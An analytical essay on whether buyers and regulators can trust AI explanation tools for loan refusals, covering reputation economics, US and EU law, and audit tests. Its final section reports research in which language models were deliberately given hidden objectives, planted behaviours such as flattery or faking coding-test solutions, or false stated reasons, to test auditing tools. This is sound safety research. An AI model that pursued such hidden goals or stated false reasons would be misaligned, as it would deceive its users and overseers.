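Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) considered a seller who could secretly lower the quality of her product. She would save money at once, but her customers would notice after using the product and wouldn't buy again. She keeps quality high only if future sales are worth more to her than the saving, so the price has to stay above her costs. Carl Shapiro (1983) explained why competitors don't undercut that price. A newcomer with a good product has to sell it cheaply until buyers learn that it is good, and the later margin pays her back.

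Suppose careful validation costs a vendor s = $20,000 a year for each lender, and the interest rate is r = 10 percent. If the vendor skips the validation, there is a chance d each year that the lender finds out and leaves. An honest vendor earns a margin of m every year. A dishonest one earns m + s, but only until the lender leaves. Apart from a common factor, the two streams of income are worth m/r and (m + s)/(r + d), so honesty pays when

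m ≥ r × s / d

| Chance per year that the lender finds out | Yearly margin needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000 |
| 5% | $40,000 |
| 1% | $200,000 |
| 0% | no margin is enough |

Reputation depends on buyers finding out whether a product worked, and buyers of AI explanations don't find out whether the explanations were accurate. A vendor can still earn a good reputation, but only for things its customers notice, such as clear charts and quick support. Even in the 2011 experiment, where buyers could see failures, reputation alone did little to reduce undertreatment.

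### When a good name gets in the way

Concern for reputation can also make an honest expert's advice worse. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki (2003) imagined a good mechanic who wants to give every car the right repair and a bad one who always replaces the engine. Drivers can see which repairs a mechanic has done but not whether the cars needed them.

Suppose drivers think there is a 10 percent chance that a mechanic is bad, meaning he replaces every engine, and half of all cars need a new engine. If an honest mechanic gets three cars in a row that need one and replaces all three engines, drivers will now think there is a 47 percent chance that he is bad. He can protect his reputation by giving the third car a tune-up, even though it needs an engine. Drivers who foresee this will stay away. Ely and Välimäki proved that if the mechanic cares enough about his future, almost all the value of the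 market disappears. Customers who also have a long-term stake can avoid this loss.

An explanation vendor worried about its reputation could face the same temptation to hide a true reason that looks like an error, such as the time of day someone applied.

Experts may also avoid useful software to protect their reputations. In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024), participants played experts who diagnosed and treated clients' problems. Less able experts diagnosed correctly 50 percent of the time and more able ones 75 percent, but clients couldn't see which experts were more able. After ten rounds, experts could rent an algorithm that raised accuracy to 90 percent if they used it properly, and clients saw who rented it.

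Able experts were much less likely to rent the algorithm than weak ones. Many apparently expected clients to see renting it as a sign of low ability. When experts could instead pay to improve their own skill, the two groups invested equally. The difference also disappeared when the algorithm was available for only one round, leaving no future reputation to protect. A respected vendor of explanations might avoid an outside testing tool for a similar reason, though nobody seems to have studied that.

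### The price of a second opinion

A driver who doubts her mechanic can ask another one. Suppose a second garage charges $50 to inspect the car, always tells the truth, and saves her $1,000 if the first garage lied about the engine. The inspection is worth the fee if more than one in 20 diagnoses like hers is false. If fraud were more common than that, every driver would check and lying would become unprofitable, but once fraud became rarer, drivers would stop checking and lying would be profitable again. Fraud therefore tends to settle near 5 percent, or near 1 percent if the inspection costs $10.

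Second opinions can limit fraud but not end it, and they cost money even when the first mechanic was honest. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer list searching for more opinions and postponing repairs among the ways that fear of overcharging makes a market less efficient. A second opinion would cost a lender much more than a driver, because the lender would have to connect the second tool to its model and records.

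The lender would also learn less from a second opinion than the driver would. A driver can try the tune-up a second mechanic recommends and see whether the car runs, but a lender has no similar way to test two explanation tools that disagree about a refusal. Both tools may be right under their own definitions.

Agreement is more reassuring, but how much more depends on whether the tools make their mistakes independently. Suppose the lender has settled on a definition, each tool names the right main reason 70 percent of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. If the tools' mistakes are independent, they will agree in about half of all cases and be right in 98 percent of those. If both run the same code with the same settings, they will always agree but still be right only 70 percent of the time. Very frequent agreement can therefore mean that both tools are excellent or that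 they are nearly the same tool. Of the five companies that supplied reasons in the FinRegLab study, four used SHAP.

Asking an outside specialist to review the tool's method may be more useful to a lender than getting a second list of reasons. Even without knowing the true reasons for any refusal, the specialist could tell the lender in an afternoon that the tool sorts SHAP values by size alone.

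### The dispute over Goodfire's essay

The interpretability company Goodfire shows how a reputation forms when experts disagree. In October 2026 its researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He estimated from preliminary audits of one open language model, Qwen3-32B, that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

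He put little weight on the 90 percent figure. He explained in a note that it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job, and that he included a number because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one. A reader without expertise is likely to miss the note and remember only the number.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes widely differing reactions to the post. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models and that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture.

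On 10 November, Goodfire followed up with the technical paper by Tigges and colleagues and a public atlas of neurons. Eighteen days later, a pseudonymous writer, inneratom-ai (2026), published an outside check, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of neurons in the parts of a model they tested, and its prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. All their figures of this kind came from one model. Using the same limit on error, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of the total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold.

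This check was useful, but it concerns how many neurons a model needs, while the essay's main claim is about whether people can understand what each neuron does. A non-expert buyer would struggle to tell whether the check had refuted Goodfire or refined one of its results.

### OpenAI as suitor and customer

While researchers argued, OpenAI was considering buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

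On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. The others were Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which all test AI systems for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. Goodfire's researchers are to use its platform to monitor and debug training runs. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

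Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". That seems fair and needn't be a criticism. OpenAI is buying help with debugging, where it can see whether the help works.

### What an outsider can infer

A small lender could take some comfort from a prominent customer like OpenAI, which has the staff and access to find out if a product doesn't work. But OpenAI's purchase is weak evidence that a tool will help with refusal letters, because OpenAI has a different use in mind and is buying a different product. It gets Goodfire's own researchers on site, while a lender would get software. A long list of customers may also be weaker evidence than it seems, since one bank may have tested the tool and the others bought it because that bank did.

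Published research is better evidence because strangers can check it, as inneratom-ai did within three weeks. It is most convincing when the researchers make predictions that can fail. Ai2, a nonprofit that releases its Olmo models together with their training data, described such a case in September 2026. Before the full run of a round of training, Goodfire predicted how it would change Olmo's behaviour. Goodfire also traced part of a rise in compliance with harmful requests to individual training examples, and tested changes to the data to reduce it. Its method also showed that the training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which nobody had thought to test for.

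Goodfire could measure these effects against Ai2's public versions of the model, and anyone else with the skill and computing power can do the same. Ai2 has its own reason to publicise the work, since it advertises the openness of its models. The research also doesn't show that a commercial product performs as well on a private model whose training data the vendor has never seen.

Open code lets a specialist see how a tool fills in missing inputs and sorts its results. This helps a lender buying the tool only if a specialist has examined the code and the vendor sells the version that was examined. The Heartbleed bug went unreported for two years in open encryption code that much of the web relied on.

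**Criticism by rivals** is worth reading when it is specific enough to check. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to publish them, but they also have their own positions to defend. Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering ten months before Cammarata's essay, so evidence that such work is easier than people thought would count against their decision. Rivals' silence is weak evidence that a tool is sound if they sell tools with the same weakness, since a vendor that criticizes SHAP's treatment of correlated inputs may be criticizing its own product too.

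### Few customers and few models

A company that studies the most advanced models needs the developers' permission as well as their money. In 2025, Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round whose investors included Anthropic. Since then, OpenAI has tried to buy the company and has given it access to unreleased work. When Anthropic's researchers publish results that support Goodfire's view of neurons, those results come from a Goodfire shareholder. There is no evidence that Goodfire has softened a finding for either company. But if it found something embarrassing to one of them, it would have to weigh publishing it against the risk of losing future access that very few firms can offer.

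Evaluators that sell no platform have this problem too. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether somebody could retrain an open model for dangerous uses, a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account.

The terms for 2026 are better in at least one case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises insights for both the public and the company.

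Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access falls far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

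A vendor with more customers would depend less on any one of them, but this would not fully solve the problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients when it approved Enron's accounts, but Enron was a very large client for its Houston office. Andersen's reputation collapsed only after Enron went bankrupt.

### Borrowing the judgement of experts

Buyers without expertise often benefit from the expertise of others. Most people who buy a camera cannot test a lens, but they get a decent one because reviewers and professionals would notice a bad one and the shop sells everyone the same model. In the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, the better tool was worth offering to everyone even though only 30 percent of buyers were informed.

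Buyers without data scientists can rely on the judgment of buyers who have them only if the vendor can't treat the two groups differently, but a software vendor knows which of its customers employ data scientists. A small lender would therefore benefit from asking for the same version, settings and validation as a large bank that uses the tool for refusal letters, and from asking the bank whether it ran its own tests before renewing its contract.

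Experts also have to publish their findings, including the bad ones. FinRegLab's researchers withheld the companies' names, so no vendor gained or lost customers because of the results. Suppose a similar study named the vendors every year and had a 50 percent chance of exposing one that skipped its validation. In the earlier calculation, the margin needed to keep a vendor from skipping validation would fall from $40,000 to $4,000, even if most of its customers could not run the test themselves.

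## Do laws that require explanations require them to be faithful?

In the United States and the European Union, a borrower who is refused credit has a legal right to the real reasons. A letter with plausible reasons can still break the law if they aren't the real ones. But the rules give little guidance on how to check.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What counts as enough | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
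| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to refused applicant | The specific main reasons, accurately described | Federal examiners, or a court if she sues |
| US guidance on model risk | Vendor to bank, if the bank insists | Whatever the bank needs to validate the model | The bank, or a reviewer it hires |
| EU data protection law | Company behind an automated decision to the person concerned | The procedure and principles actually applied, in an intelligible form | A data protection authority or a court |
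| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Maker of an AI system to the company using it | Enough information to interpret the output | Mostly the maker itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Company using the system to the affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | National authorities |

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an applicant must give her specific reasons or tell her how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered, and to include every principal one. If the age of her car was a principal factor in the model's decision, the lender must disclose it, even if she cannot see what it has to do with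 repaying a loan.

This rule puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. A rejection letter that cites unstable employment is unlawful if employment played no part in the decision, however sensible the reason sounds. If a lender's model lowers applicants' scores for applying at three in the morning, and that was a main reason for a rejection, the lender has to say so.

However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can cite "length of employment" without saying what length would have been better. The lender therefore doesn't have to say which direction of change would help, which would often be wrong if it were based on SHAP values, but the applicant has to guess.

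The commentary also gives the lender some choice about what counts as a main reason. For scoring systems, it suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, and it allows either of two averages.

| | Debt | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 35 |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 25 | 42 |

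Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on debt and 5 on credit history, so debt comes first. Compared with those who only just passed, she is 5 short on debt and 12 on credit history, so credit history comes first. Both letters would be lawful. A neural network does not award points for each factor, so the lender needs an explanation tool to produce something similar. Using the tool involves further choices, such as how to fill in missing inputs.

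### A circular that lasted three years

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, published *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. The circular concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that a lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence.

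In an endnote on explanation tools, the CFPB wrote that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It added that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. The endnote came close to requiring a test of faithfulness, but it did not name a test or a pass mark, so a lender could have pointed to almost any validation report to show that it had complied.

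The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The circular interpreted the Act, so the duty to give reasons remains in force without it. A lender that gives false reasons is still breaking the law, but an applicant's lawyer can no longer cite a current official statement that the lender should have validated its explanation tool.

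### Guidance on models that banks buy

In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies the same principles to a vendor's model as to the bank's own, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, having it validated, and checking over time that it remains accurate.

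An explanation tool arguably counts as a model under this guidance. The regulators define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, and SHAP uses game theory to produce such estimates. But they mention interpretability measures only as a way to assess other models when reviewing the underlying theory is less practical, and they do not discuss how a bank should assess the measures themselves. They also recommend comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, but a bank cannot do this for the reasons in a refusal letter.

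The guidance also puts little pressure on banks. It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law, which could include sending inaccurate refusal letters. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, so it does not cover a language model that drafts the letters. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring on the same day. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

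Supervisors elsewhere face the same difficulty. A 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, suggested that supervisors might accept models that are hard to explain if the models perform better and banks add safeguards. For models used to calculate how much capital a bank must hold, the safeguards might include limits on where the bank may use these models. This approach makes sense for protecting a bank from losses, because better predictions can make up for poorer explanations, but it doesn't help a refused applicant find out why she was turned down.

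### What examinations achieve

Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) about how American lenders test their models for discrimination. The study does not cover refusal letters, but it is good evidence of how lenders respond to a duty when outsiders can hardly see whether they meet it.

All the participants who worked for regulated lenders described a dedicated fair-lending team. They worried more about government examiners than about lawsuits. One lawyer said the team searched for less discriminatory models mostly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam". Examinations work well for credence goods because examiners can inspect a lender even if nobody has complained about it. American employment discrimination law, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints.

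Examiners expected lenders to test their models but never prescribed exactly how, and practice varied widely. One participant's firm built many alternative models and looked for the fairest. Some firms rejected any alternative that was even slightly less accurate. One firm often skipped statistical testing if a model used only ordinary credit data. An engineer said that many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search that would satisfy the regulator, and much of the work went into memos justifying disparities the lender had decided to keep. A duty to validate explanations without an agreed test would probably produce many similar memos.

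A faithfulness test might spread if a regulator published one. Many lenders, for example, began estimating applicants' race from their surnames and addresses after the CFPB described a free way to do it. Those involved knew the method was imperfect, but it gave everyone a common starting point.

Lenders might keep using a method after it stops being useful. Most participants said their firms tried to reduce discrimination mainly by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. Several thought this no longer worked for complex models, but lenders hesitated to adopt newer methods that regulators had not clearly approved.

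Black and colleagues interviewed no one from smaller lenders, and some participants may have made their employers look better than they were. The interviews also took place before the federal government retreated from this work. The CFPB has since said it will not pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence, and it has removed liability for "disparate impact" (unjustified harm to a protected group, intended or not) from Regulation B. Courts have consistently found that the Act itself covers such harm, but examiners can keep lenders careful only while their agency wants them to.

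### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer in Austria, known in court as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false, because the operator had refused her based on the real assessment. The court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. CK could then have seen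 whether the rule treated similar people alike, which is similar to the look-alike test in the American lending study.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether this information must be detailed enough for the person to check that the decision was really based on it. The Vienna court warned that any company could otherwise give false information.

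The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) holds that CK, the person assessed, has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A false account therefore does not satisfy the law, and the company must also explain why its real assessment differed from the result it sent her. The company must explain even a complex procedure, but a bare formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand it.

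The CJEU gave CK much less on verification. It answered that another part of the same article lets people check whether their personal data are correct. That would help if the company had her address wrong, but it would not show her whether the address affected her score.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access in such cases. The authority or court can examine information that the person may not see, and it must balance the interests in disclosure, but the ruling does not set out a test of whether the explanation is true.

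The judges suggested that an explanation could, for example, tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can easily check such a statement, but Goethals and colleagues showed that it can also choose one that suits it.

The case also shows how persistent a person may have to be to enforce this right. CK already had a final Austrian judgment in her favour in October 2019. The European ruling came more than five years later and sent the dispute back to a court in Vienna.

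### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the maker of such a system to design it so that the company using it can interpret the output. The instructions must be correct and, where applicable, describe what the system can do to help explain its outputs. A maker could probably comply by including a SHAP chart and accurately describing its limitations in the instructions, because the duty of correctness applies to the instructions and not to each chart.

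Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when a company uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects her. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This can help people who fall outside the GDPR right because a human made the final decision. An explanation that misstated the system's role would hardly be meaningful, but the article does not set out how to test an explanation.

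These duties were due to apply from August 2026, until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. The National Law Review reports that the high-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for uses including credit assessment. Article 13 is one of those obligations. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the list of exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not include it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. A lender might argue that it has no high-risk system until the rules for classifying such systems take effect, and it is not settled whether that argument is correct.

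The makers of credit-scoring systems will mostly assess their own compliance. If they follow harmonised European standards, they are presumed to meet the legal duties those standards cover. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting these standards, including one on record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. The drafts will probably not include a test of faithfulness, since Article 13 does not require one.

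### Can a duty to explain backfire?

Economists have also asked whether such duties are a good idea. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two firms that sell an AI-based product, such as a loan. Apart from a basic value that is the same at both firms, a customer gets

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much she cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is her loss from an explanation that doesn't suit her. It depends on d, the distance between the explanation she wants and the one the firm offers, and on t, how much that mismatch matters. The regulator sets ξ, the share of a full explanation that firms must provide. At ξ = 1, everyone gets a complete explanation and the mismatch disappears.

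In this model, firms can provide explanations for free but must pay to raise quality. If their explanations differ, customers have a reason to prefer one firm, which lets both charge more. As the firms get closer to explaining everything, they become more alike and compete harder on price.

When the firms use different explanation methods and customers choose mainly by explanation, each firm charges t(1 − ξ) and serves half the market. The results below assume that t is 100 and each firm spends 1 on quality.

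| Share of a full explanation required | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 49 |
| 50% | 50 | 24 |
| 90% | 10 | 4 |
| 98% | 2 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 |

Customers gain from each increase up to 98 percent because explanations improve while prices fall. At 100 percent, firms cannot recover what they spend on quality, so they leave the market and customers get nothing.

In this version of the model, Mohammadi and colleagues find that compulsory explanation usually makes society better off than letting firms opt out, although it adds nothing when customers care little about explanations. This version therefore does not support a general case against mandates. The published version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025), assumes a regulator who wants to maximise consumers' gains, and finds that flexible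 rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation.

The model also concerns how much firms explain. A low level of explanation might cover two of the eight factors behind a decision, and a high level six. Every explanation in the model is true, and customers know how much each firm explains before they choose, so the model cannot show that a duty to be truthful would do harm. A law could require only two reasons, well below the level at which firms leave, and still require both to be the real ones.

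The model's results also call for caution because it has only two firms and has not been fitted to data from a real market. It leaves out the risk that people learn to game a system from its explanations, and this could make a strict rule look better than it is. For lending, the most important omission is the applicant who is refused, whom these laws are meant to help, because the model assumes that every customer buys from one of the firms.

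### People who are not customers

An applicant who is refused credit does not buy the explanation tool, so she has little influence over its quality. She also cannot choose a lender because it explains refusals honestly, since she would see its explanation only after being refused.

Accurate reasons are still useful to credit applicants. The US Congress wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes in their files and improve their credit. It also expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. That deterrent disappears if a lender can pick a harmless reason and nobody checks it.

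A strict duty could hurt other applicants, however. A lender that cannot validate a complex model's explanations may have to use a simpler model that turns away more people who would have repaid. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that this loss of accuracy is often unnecessary, because simple models can be about as accurate on well-organised data. But suppose she is wrong in some case, and the simpler model wrongly refuses 200 more people out of 10,000, while the complex one would have sent false reasons to 3,000. The 200 would never learn that a rule about explanations led to their refusal, nor would the 3,000 have learned that their reasons were false. What lenders pay for explanation tools doesn't reflect either group's losses, so a regulator would have to measure both.

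## How could an auditor test a claim about interpretability?

The laws on refusal letters do not name a test of whether the stated reasons are true, so an auditor has to design one. The claim "our explanations are faithful" is too vague to test, because the vendor could answer any bad result by saying it meant "faithful" in another sense.

### A claim that can fail

Before anyone sees a result, the vendor has to settle which model the claim covers, which inputs, what each explanation predicts, and how often the prediction may be wrong. For a lender, the claim might read:

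> This claim covers version 12 of the credit model and the applicants it refused last quarter. For at least nine in ten refusal letters, changing the input behind the first reason to the typical value among approved applicants lowers the predicted risk of default by at least five percentage points.

The auditor can test the claim without knowing the true reasons for any refusal. She draws letters at random, changes the input and reruns the model. The claim also states the replacement value, because two competent testers who choose different values can rank the same tools in opposite orders.

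As written, the claim has the same weakness as Zest AI's test of its refusal reasons, because a tool that named other inputs might also pass. So the explanation should also predict which changes will make little difference.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for language models. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of numbers a function returned as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled the model. When it changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies.

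Thousands of such experiments gave the researchers a set of predictions with known results. They counted a predicted effect as real if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as absent if the change was 15 points or less. The false predictions were hard to spot because the investigator had found each one promising enough to test. A full investigation cost only a dollar or two.

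Karvonen and colleagues also compared each tool with a predictor that was given the model's input and output but no explanation. An auditor needs this comparison too. If a loan officer can predict the model's behavior just as well from the application form alone, the explanation adds no useful information about that behavior, even if it is true.

### Planted faults

Prediction tests cover only the changes that somebody thinks of making. An auditor can also plant a fault in a model and so know the right explanation in advance. She might train a copy of the credit model on altered records so that it penalises people who apply at night. She then asks the tool to explain why the copy refused applications that it would have accepted at another hour, and counts how often the hour appears among the reasons.

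The auditor first has to check that the model really has the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on an irrelevant mark, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the mark to other images switched its answer more than 85 percent of the time. They also trained models without the fault, whose answers switched less than 10 percent of the time.

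The test needs sound models to reveal false alarms, because a tool that reported a fault in every model would pass a test that used only faulty ones. In these experiments, several attribution methods highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it, so an engineer using them could have wrongly concluded that a sound model was faulty.

False alarms are also a bigger problem when faults are rare. Suppose a tool catches 95 percent of faults and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models. Among 2,000 models, of which 100 are faulty, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag another 95, so half of its alarms will be false.

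Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who did not know what fault to look for gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. Among people who knew about the possible faults, the median rating fell to 2 only for those using a method that measures how much a model relies on concepts the user names. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020) had earlier found that people relied mainly on the models' predictions and failed to identify defective models from attributions.

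An auditor should therefore not tell the person using the tool what the fault is. In a vendor's demonstration, the salesperson running the tool usually already knows what it will find.

### How many faults are enough?

Suppose a vendor claims that its tool misses fewer than 5 percent of faults. If the true miss rate were exactly 5 percent, the tool would find n faults in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability is 0.051 for 58 faults and 0.048 for 59, so finding 59 out of 59 faults supports the claim with 95 percent confidence.

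| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed if the tool misses none | Faults needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor has to decide how many faults to test before she starts. If she plans to test the tool on 59 faults and adds more whenever it misses one, she will pass bad tools too often.

A strict test also fails some good tools. A tool that misses 1 percent of faults has a 55 percent chance of finding 59 in a row. If the auditor plants 93 faults and allows one miss, that tool's chance of passing rises to 76 percent, while a tool that misses 5 percent of faults still passes no more than 5 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so showing that a tool wrongly flags fewer than 5 percent of sound models requires testing it on another 59 models, all sound, without it flagging any.

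The calculation assumes that the faults are drawn independently from the kinds of fault the buyer cares about. If all fifty-nine models penalised night-time applications, the auditor would learn that the tool finds that fault, but almost nothing about whether it would detect a penalty for living in a particular district.

### What audit teams and tools have found

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, while the others could also study its internals and training data. This suggests that access matters, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. People also can't repeat such an exercise once they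 know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which could start each investigation afresh. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and made four versions of each, making 56 models. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

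The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 percent. All three used a second AI to write many varied prompts and collected the replies, without looking inside the model. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped in the easiest group of models, where success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. In two other groups, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3 percent because it often caused models to report faults they did not have.

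None of these results comes near the standard in the table above. A tool that finds 58 percent of faults has less than a 1 percent chance of finding nine in a row. The scoring was also generous, since an agent with one right guess and nine wrong ones counted as successful. A buyer would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right. AuditBench does not give a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour.

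A user can also fail to understand good evidence that a tool finds. In one case, a tool's readings of a model's internals pointed to programming-contest problems, which was close to the habit planted in the model, faking solutions to coding tests. The agent using the tool asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit. An auditor should therefore test the tool with the kind of person who will use it, since a loan officer may get less from it than the vendor's engineers do.

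*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to lending. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a known rule that used between one and four of the fields. Some models also learned to state their true rule, some learned to state a false one, and some gave no reasons. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without help from a tool, and then predicted 90 more.

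| Extra help for the agent | Accuracy when models state true reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own continuation after "because" | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, an attribution method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Concepts from a sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

True reasons helped the agent most, and it did slightly worse with false reasons than with none. Relevance patching and a simpler gradient-based method were the only tools that consistently helped, typically by three to five points. Their gains shrank for complicated rules. When the rule had four fields, every method scored between 57 and 61 percent, compared with about 50 for guessing.

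In a refusal letter, naming the right fields matters more than giving exact thresholds, and relevance patching did better at identifying the fields. For models that gave no reasons, it raised the agent's score from 62 to 78 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missing fields and wrongly named ones.

Zhong and colleagues also found why some of the other tools failed. For one tool, the field being scored explained 47 percent of the variation in importance scores, and whether the model's rule used that field explained about 2 percent. The tool would have given a car's brand much the same score whether or not the model used it. For relevance patching, whether the rule used the field explained about 56 percent of the variation. An auditor can repeat this check on any attribution tool if she has a few dozen models whose rules she knows.

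### Are planted faults like real ones?

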